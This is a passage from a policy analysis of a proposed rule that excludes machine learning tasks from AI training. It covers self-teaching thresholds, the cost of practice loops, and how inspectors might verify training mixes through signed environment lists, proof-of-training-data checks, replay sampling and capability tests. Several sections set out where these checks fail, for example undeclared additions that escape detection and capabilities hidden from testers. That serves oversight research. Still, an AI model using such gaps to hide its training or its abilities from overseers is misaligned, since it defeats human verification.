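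If a developer discarded the adapter after obtaining the kernel, little of the skill would last. But the developer could keep the adapter or train its next model on the 25,600 attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem improved a model's results on other problems from the same collection, so practice on one kernel may well help with the next. At $500 per kernel, using the method on 200 kernels would cost about $100,000.

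*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a variant that trains only a small guidance model, which proposes high-level changes. The much larger model that writes the solutions stays unchanged. A rule about how a developer trains its main model would not apply to this variant, even though the system as a whole had learned from practice on machine learning tasks.

### Logs of work

An agent's everyday work can also produce training data. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run became unstable. The session's log contains each command and its output, the researcher's corrections, and whether the fix worked. An AI company can select the successful sessions and train its next model to imitate them. NVIDIA did something similar when it included samples from an internal kernel-writing agent in the tuning data for Nemotron.

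A shortage of logs is unlikely to be a problem. *MLExpert* got much of its gain from 636 recorded attempts. A company whose staff ran 1,000 agent sessions a day on machine learning would collect more than that in a day, though it would have to find the good ones.

None of the self-teaching studies described here trained on logs of real research, so they don't estimate the effect of doing so. They do show that failures can be useful. For example, *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) constructs new software bugs from a model's failed attempts in the previous round. A company could similarly turn a failed experiment into a practice task.

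A model could also learn research judgment from logs, a skill that is hard for programs to score. When people decide which experiments an agent should run, the logs record their decisions and the results. The other two routes don't provide such examples. A developer could extend the exclusion rule to tuning data, but it would have to sort its daily work into permitted and excluded sessions.

### The threshold for self-teaching

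A model can practice on tasks it writes for itself only if it sometimes succeeds at them. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a group of $G$ attempts gives no signal if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of this is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G.$$

The table applies the formula to groups of eight. The last column divides eight by the share of groups that do give a signal.

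| Success rate | Groups with no signal | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 8 |
| 10% | 43% | 14 |
| 5% | 66% | 24 |
| 1% | 92% | 104 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

Learning slows gradually as the success rate falls, so the choice of threshold depends partly on the budget. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) sets it at the success rate below which most groups give no signal, which is about 8 percent for groups of eight and about 1 percent for groups of 64. According to *DRIFT* (2026), at least 83 percent of groups of eight should give a signal when the success rate is between 20 and 80 percent.

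Groups with both successes and failures also produce smaller updates when successes are rare. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for a group of $G$ attempts with $k$ successes. This expression equals 0.33 for one success in eight attempts and 0.5 for four.

In practice, more groups give no signal than the average success rate implies, because some tasks tend to be trivial for a model and others impossible. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured this with a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The model solved 32.5 percent of the problems on average, so the formula predicts that 56 percent of groups of two will give no signal, but the actual share was 90 percent.

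Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with software tasks that a model had generated. Their student model made four attempts at each of 63 tasks. It failed all four attempts on 47 and passed all four on 3, so it could learn from only the other 13 (21 percent).

A change to the algorithm can lower the threshold. Nie and colleagues gave every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, instead of scoring each answer against its group's average. With groups of four answers, this raised the trained model's accuracy from 28.4 to 73.8 percent. When every answer in a group is wrong, training makes those answers less likely, which makes a correct answer in a later group more likely. But the method can't help if the model has no chance of answering correctly.

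### Getting past the threshold

Transfer from other training can raise a model's success rate without any machine learning practice. In Surge AI's coding study, training on 1,700 coding tasks raised the model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 3 from 1.4 to 12.1 percent. If every task were equally hard, the share of groups of eight attempts that give no training signal would fall from about 90 to 36 percent. Under an exclusion rule, ordinary software training could make a model capable enough to start learning from machine learning tasks it generates for itself.

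Partial credit lets a model learn from a more common success when full success is rare. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that the standard algorithm works with any numerical reward, so a group of attempts gives a training signal whenever its scores differ. If a model never wins a medal in a Kaggle contest but produces a valid submission half the time, giving some credit for valid submissions would produce a signal in 99 percent of groups of eight attempts.

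Saving partial progress during a search also raises the success rate. Suppose a kernel needs two improvements, and the model has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. An attempt from scratch succeeds 1 percent of the time, so 92 percent of groups give no signal. If the scaffold has already saved a kernel with one of the improvements, an attempt that starts from it succeeds 10 percent of the time, and only 43 percent of groups give no signal. TTT-Discover depends heavily on saved solutions, since its training achieved almost nothing without them.

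The largest increases came from imitation. At the original model's success rate of 0.4 percent on CUDA fusion tasks, about 98 percent of the Coder's groups of five would have given no signal. Imitation raised the success rate to 59 percent, at which only about 8 percent of groups would give no signal. A rule that covered only reinforcement learning would have left the imitation stage in place. If the rule had also covered tuning examples, the Coder would have had almost nothing to learn from.

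The teacher may not need to be the better model. Liang and colleagues' teacher was a small Qwen model that solved 192 of 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, slightly fewer than the student's 199. The student learned from the teacher's successes on tasks the student had always failed, and then solved 208 of 688 tasks, up from 195. The gain is small enough to be partly luck, but it suggests that the developer of the strongest model could use a weaker one as a teacher, provided that the two succeed at different tasks.

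Frontier models are already well past the threshold on Kaggle-style tasks, since the best agents win medals in more than 70 percent of MLE-bench contests. They could therefore immediately start practicing on tasks they generate themselves, whatever the supplied training mix contained. The agents' failures on two unpublished papers suggest that open-ended research would be harder to practice this way, because a model can't easily teach itself when it almost never succeeds and no program can recognize a success.

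### Where the loop stalls

In the published experiments, models that teach themselves improve for a while and then level off. Liang and colleagues ran their own version of Meta's self-play method without a teacher, and the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose only from 27.7 to 29.1 percent. Part of that gain came from a short imitation stage at the start. With a stronger teacher and better selection of tasks, the model reached 31.7 percent. The gain at Meta was probably larger partly because Wei and colleagues started from a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and so had more left to learn.

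Building tasks from more software issues helped only slightly. Liang and colleagues started with 101 real issues, then repeated the training with 400 and 1,000. Scores on SWE-bench Pro leveled off at 32.0, 32.6 and 33.3 percent, respectively. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were 17.5, 17.7 and 16.1 percent, so the extra practice at fixing bugs did not improve performance on command-line tasks.

One likely reason is that self-generated tasks stay close to what people provided. The Proposer in *KernelZero* recombines operations from a fixed list, and the puzzle-solving model can adjust only 24 settings. Such variations can make a model more reliable at familiar work, but no model in these studies did anything like inventing a new kind of research problem. Under an exclusion rule, self-teaching is therefore more likely to restore routine engineering skill than to produce new research ability.

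Models also write flawed scoring programs. Wei and colleagues needed a long list of checks to confirm that each bug was real and that the tests could detect it. Machine learning tasks can go wrong in more ways. For example, a generated dataset might list all the sick patients before the healthy ones, which would let an agent predict the diagnosis from the row number. The agent would earn a high reward and learn to look for such shortcuts. About a quarter of the Kaggle-style tasks that language models drafted for Zhou and colleagues failed automatic checks, and such checks can miss subtle leaks.

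The cost depends on how quickly a program can score an attempt. The four rounds in *KernelZero* took about 290 GPU-hours on A100s, excluding the imitation stage, or less than $1,200 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier for the faster H100. Attempts at Kaggle-style tasks take longer to score. A system has to attempt a new task several times just to find out whether it has the right difficulty, which takes minutes with tiny datasets and hours with full-sized ones. A large company could afford to do this for thousands of tasks, even with full-sized datasets. For experiments that take days on many chips, even measuring the difficulty would be expensive.

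None of these studies reports starting with a model whose developer had withheld machine learning tasks from its training. Wei and colleagues started with a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, but they don't describe removing machine learning from its earlier training. The other models may have practiced machine learning engineering before the experiments began, so their results could overstate how quickly a model would learn it under an exclusion rule. A researcher could test this by extending the experiment proposed earlier for the transfer ratio. The copy trained without machine learning tasks would write its own tasks and practice on them, and the researcher would measure how much of the gap to the other copy it closed, and at what cost.

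## Checking that a developer's training mix leaves these tasks out

To prove that it followed an exclusion rule, a developer has to account for all of its training, because it could have used a covered environment in any part that the records leave out. Proving that it did use a particular environment is easier, since that takes only a logged rollout and the weight update that followed.

An inspector would need to know that the developer's list of environments is complete, that nothing on it belongs to the excluded class, and that the model on sale was trained only on the listed environments. Completeness is the hardest to establish. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests using compute accounting. The developer would document every job its data centers ran and show that none was prohibited and that the jobs add up to the data centers' full capacity. *Hardware-Level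 Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey, describes the equipment this would need, an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that keeps verifiable records of training.

Compute accounting is well suited to checking a promise not to train a model above a certain size, because a run that large would leave a lot of compute unaccounted for. Practice on machine learning tasks would leave very little. Even the 13,800 rollouts on full-sized Kaggle contests discussed earlier would need only about 15,000 GPU-hours for running code, or 0.6 percent of what a data center with 100,000 GPUs supplies in a day. Generating the model's text would add to this, but the accounts would still have to be extremely accurate to reveal the practice.

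### The list of environments

The easiest check is a signed list. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of each environment, then signs and dates the list of hashes. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. At first the inspector sees only the hashes, so the developer doesn't have to reveal valuable tasks. If the inspector later asks for one of the environments, they can recompute its hash to confirm that the developer hasn't changed it since signing. But the inspector can't tell from the list whether the developer left any environments off it, or what the listed environments contain.

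Each hash has to cover the instruction, the sandbox and the scoring program together, because a new scoring program can turn a permitted task into an excluded one. Self-generated tasks are harder to list because they don't exist when training starts. The developer would have to hash each new task before its first rollout and add it to a list whose entries nobody can delete.

To find out what the environments contain, the inspector can pick some at random and read them. If a list of 10,000 includes $m$ covered environments, a random sample of $n$ misses all of them with a probability of about

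$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^m.$$

The inspector would need to read about 390 environments to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 75 covered ones. If there were only nine covered environments, the number of tasks that produced a measurable gain in *ML-Agent*, the inspector would need to read about 2,800, which would take one person about 12 weeks at ten minutes each. The language-model filter described earlier could shorten this work.

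Sampling rollouts works better than sampling the list of environments, because a developer may use one environment once and another ten thousand times. A rollout also shows what the agent did, so the inspector can see if the agent spent forty steps comparing classifiers in a task labeled "business analytics".

Some tasks are hard to classify, so even a careful developer could let a few covered environments through by mistake. Finding one wouldn't always mean the developer had cheated, and a workable rule would probably have to tolerate a small share of covered rollouts.

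### From the logs to the weights

Reading the listed tasks achieves little if the developer trained on others. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector which data produced a set of weights. In their version, the developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The inspector picks two neighboring checkpoints, $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$, and repeats the training between them. Chips introduce small random differences, so the repeat ends at slightly different weights, $\hat W_i$. The inspector accepts the segment if the error

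$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

is small. For example, if both versions moved 10 units from the starting checkpoint and ended 0.1 units apart, the error is 1 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends the same kind of spot check for declared training. It also describes how code that a developer presents as training could do something else, so an inspector has to read the code as well as the data.

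Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the training itself. Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that takes less. They found that a language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and that this advantage fades. The test uses this effect and can confirm that the developer used the declared data at the declared point in training. The test and a check on the order of the data together take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training.

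Unfortunately, an exclusion rule needs the opposite test, one that detects undeclared data, and the inspector can't look for signs of that data without knowing what text to try. When the researchers secretly added data to one segment of a small model's training, the low-compute test found nothing. They did detect the addition from an unusually large change in the weights, and again by repeating that segment of training. They acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would escape these checks. They also say their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because one of its defenses fixes the order of the data in advance, and in reinforcement learning the model produces its data during training.

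*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closer to what an exclusion rule needs. Its system records every weight update in a signed chain, where each entry depends on the previous one. An entry contains a hash of the data and compressed fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The fingerprint at the end of one update must match the fingerprint at the start of the next, which makes it hard to hide extra training between updates. To catch extra training within an update, the system repeats a random 1 percent of the updates on the developer's own machines. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the whole system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

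An inspector can also use the system to check whether a specific text, such as a known Kaggle task, was in the training data. The inspector can't use it to check for everything that resembles that task, so somebody still has to read the data.

A 1 percent replay rate is reasonable for pretraining, which has many thousands of updates, but reinforcement learning on agentic tasks can have far fewer. If $k$ updates include undeclared rollouts, the chance that none of them is replayed is $0.99^k$. Surge AI's coding run had 108 rounds. With one update per round and undeclared rollouts in every round, the developer would have a 34 percent chance of escaping detection. Replaying 3 percent of updates would reduce this to about 4 percent. If only ten updates included undeclared rollouts, a 95 percent chance of catching one would require replaying about 26 percent of all updates.

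Liu and Sharma tested their system on pretraining and on models with at most 2 billion parameters. They also assume that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the records. Trusted hardware could help protect such a program, although *OVIG* (2026), which presents another way to verify training, notes that trusted hardware has weaknesses.

Cryptographic proofs can provide stronger guarantees without revealing the data, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes them as much harder to produce for training than for running a finished model. One method that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, each update would take about a day for a trillion-parameter model.

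Nobody appears to have demonstrated a complete record of this kind for agentic reinforcement learning. In principle, an inspector could take the logged rollouts as given and repeat only the weight updates, to check that the logged rollouts produced the weights. The inspector could also rerun some of the logged commands in the listed sandboxes and compare the outputs and scores, to check that the logs came from the declared environments. Rerunning commands looks practical for ordinary software tasks, whose tests finish in seconds.

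The records also have to go back far enough to show earlier training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, considers a developer who trains on private data first and on the trust's data afterwards. A model could likewise be trained on machine learning tasks before the recorded run begins, or be tuned to imitate rollouts from another model that had been trained on them. If the rule covered these cases, the inspector would also need records of the starting weights and the tuning data.

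### Sandboxes, invoices and people

Records of computer use inside a sandbox don't depend on the developer's list, so they can help reveal what is missing from it. They show how long each program ran, how much memory it used and whether it ran on a GPU. An agent that trains an image classifier may keep a GPU busy for minutes, while the tests for a bug fix may need only seconds on an ordinary processor. A large group of GPU sandboxes with no declared purpose would be worth investigating.

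Records of computer use show the amount and type of calculation, though, not what the agent was practicing. A physics simulation can look like a training job, and machine learning practice on tiny datasets uses very little computing. No published study appears to have tested how well these records separate machine learning tasks from others.

Measurements of a whole data center are even less specific. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026), the IFP report discussed earlier, describes meters that would use power draw to tell whether a data center is training models or running them. Early evidence suggests that this is easy if the operator isn't hiding anything, but it may fail if the operator disguises the work. Even a perfect meter could show at most that reinforcement learning was under way, not whether the agents were practicing web design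 or Kaggle contests.

Purchase records provide evidence from outside the company. Invoices and delivery lists show which environments a developer bought from vendors such as Surge AI. If vendors also hashed each environment on delivery, an inspector could check which environments appeared on the developer's training list. But buying a task doesn't prove that the developer trained on it, because developers also buy tasks for testing. A lack of purchases is even weaker evidence that the developer left these tasks out, since it can write tasks itself, have a model generate them, or download public ones such as ByteDance's 6,000 kernel tasks.

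Resident inspectors can talk to staff, watch projects develop and notice undocumented work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. But a few inspectors can't follow every training job at an AI company, and they see only what they are given access to.

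Employees who could act as whistleblowers already have access to the training mix. Suppose 30 employees would have to know about a hidden set of machine learning tasks, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one would do so is 79 percent. But colleagues influence one another, so their decisions would not be independent, and some may not realize that the rule covers a task. Automation could also reduce the number of people who know. Chan and colleagues warn that AI companies may involve fewer human researchers in the future, but add that AI systems leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit.

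### Testing the finished model

An outsider can test a finished model without seeing its training, but *OVIG* notes that a model's behavior doesn't by itself establish that the developer followed the declared training process. A high score on machine learning tasks may come from transfer from other training tasks, so the inspector needs to know what a compliant model would score. The experiment proposed earlier for the transfer ratio could provide an estimate once someone runs it.

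Even with a known compliant model for comparison, chance makes small differences hard to detect. If two models each succeed at a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, and every attempt is independent, the difference that separates them at the 95 percent level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a success rate of 30 percent, this threshold is about 15 percentage points on 75 tasks, the size of MLE-bench, and about 27 points on 22 tasks, the size of MLE-bench Lite. A true difference of 15 points on 75 tasks would pass the threshold only about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true difference would have to be about 21 points on 75 tasks and 39 on 22. Reinforcement learning on machine learning tasks added 10.6 points in *MLExpert*, so one run of each model would usually miss an effect of that size.

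Repeating the test averages out luck. Four runs of each model would halve the 15-point margin to about 7 points, if luck on individual attempts caused all the variation. But some contests are hard for every model, and the inspector can allow for this with a paired comparison, which looks at both models' results on the same task. Two models that each succeeded independently at 30 percent of tasks would get different results on 42 percent of them. If they actually differ on only 20 percent, because they find the same tasks hard, the margin for one run each falls to

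$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{75}} \approx 0.10,$$

or 10 points. On 22 tasks it falls to about 19. Four paired runs on 75 tasks would reduce the margin to about 5 points, provided that the remaining disagreements are due to luck.

Repeating the test can't correct a poor estimate of the score a compliant model would get. If that estimate has a standard error of 5 points, because training runs vary or the comparison model differs from the one under inspection, the 95 percent margin of error stays near 10 points. Even with that margin, about 2.5 percent of compliant models would score suspiciously high by chance, so an inspector who tested 40 compliant models a year could expect about one false alarm.

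Low scores don't prove compliance either. The model may have practiced a kind of machine learning work that the test leaves out, and Choi and colleagues note that developers can hide a model's capabilities from outside testers. Comparing scores on several related skills would be more informative than looking at one score. A model that is ordinary at general programming but exceptional at GPU kernels would raise more suspicion than one that is good at both. An inspector could reasonably respond by reading more kernel-related rollouts, but the result alone wouldn't justify a penalty.

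### What current proposals and laws cover

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give inspectors most of the access they need to check an exclusion rule. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence, mainly by limiting the scale of training and restricting some AI research. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, and additional training of existing models above $10^{23}$. Before any other run above $10^{22}$ operations, the developer would have to report all its training code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and could demand changes or withhold approval. The coalition could also ask for checkpoints during training.

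The draft counts reinforcement learning and self-play as training, so these provisions could apply to training environments. But inspectors would compare the training code with a list of approved techniques, such as algorithms and methods of generating data. The list doesn't sort tasks by subject, so a run could use only approved techniques and still include Kaggle contests. An exclusion rule would need its own list of excluded tasks.

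The reporting threshold is also too high to cover much practice on machine learning tasks. Zhou and colleagues' training used about 6,400 rollouts. Even at 100,000 tokens per rollout, generating the text and training a 14-billion-parameter model on it would take about $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, less than 1 percent of the $10^{22}$ threshold. Under the draft, a developer could do a separate run of this size without reporting its data.

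The draft provides for cameras, power measurements, on-site inspectors and reruns of declared jobs at monitored data centers. To verify its limits on research, it suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations. It also protects whistleblowers. These measures would help an inspector find an unlisted project, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

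IFP's recommendations are more modest and aim to make verification possible later. Fist and colleagues say the field is in its infancy, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide by some optimistic measures. They propose that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology. The consortium would pay for prototypes, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a data center where others could verify the work. In a larger competition, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, then win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for catching other teams doing so.

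One example from Fist and colleagues is close to an exclusion rule. Companies could prove to one another, without revealing their data, that none of them trains on research about making viruses more dangerous. Fist and colleagues cite the work on proof of training data as preliminary evidence that this may be possible. They are less hopeful about a rule that would allow reinforcement learning only if it aimed to make models safer, which may be impossible to verify even in principle. An exclusion rule avoids that problem because it depends on what a task requires, not on why the developer included it.

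They also discuss using a trusted AI system as an inspector. It would read a company's confidential files, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then lose its memory of the files. This suits an exclusion rule well, since reading thousands of environments is the slow part of an inspection. But a company might mislead the system, and IFP expects a continuing contest between inspectors and companies.

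No US law that Fist and colleagues describe requires a developer to disclose its training environments. A California law has limited requirements to publish documentation on training data. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but neither requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. In January 2024 the federal government used emergency powers to collect information on frontier development. It later proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finalized it.

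Bills in Congress wouldn't fill this gap, because they concern a model's behavior and risks rather than the tasks it trained on. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of law, but it might not protect an employee who reports that a developer broke a voluntary promise to exclude these tasks. A legal duty to exclude them would therefore also strengthen whistleblowing.

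METR's review of Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders extensive access, but it covered benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting on how companies divide their computing among activities. Such reports could show how much computing a company uses for reinforcement learning, but they would need another category to break this down by subject. IFP asks companies to publicly disclose what data they train on but opposes making this compulsory.

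A government would probably need a new law to require approval of training mixes. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that US courts would likely accept government approval of AI models if Congress explicitly authorized it. They worry that agencies would write the detailed rules too slowly to keep up with the technology. A rule against publishing research would face a much stricter constitutional test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Requiring developers to submit their environments for inspection looks closer to approving a product than to censoring research.

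Within one country, the threat of legal action could make up for some of the missing technology. Fist and colleagues think this may already make domestic enforcement feasible. To enforce an exclusion rule, a law could require executives to sign the list of environments and punish false statements. Inspectors could also read random rollouts and interview staff. Rival countries couldn't rely on each other's courts, so they would need either much more intrusive inspections or the verification tools that IFP wants to develop.
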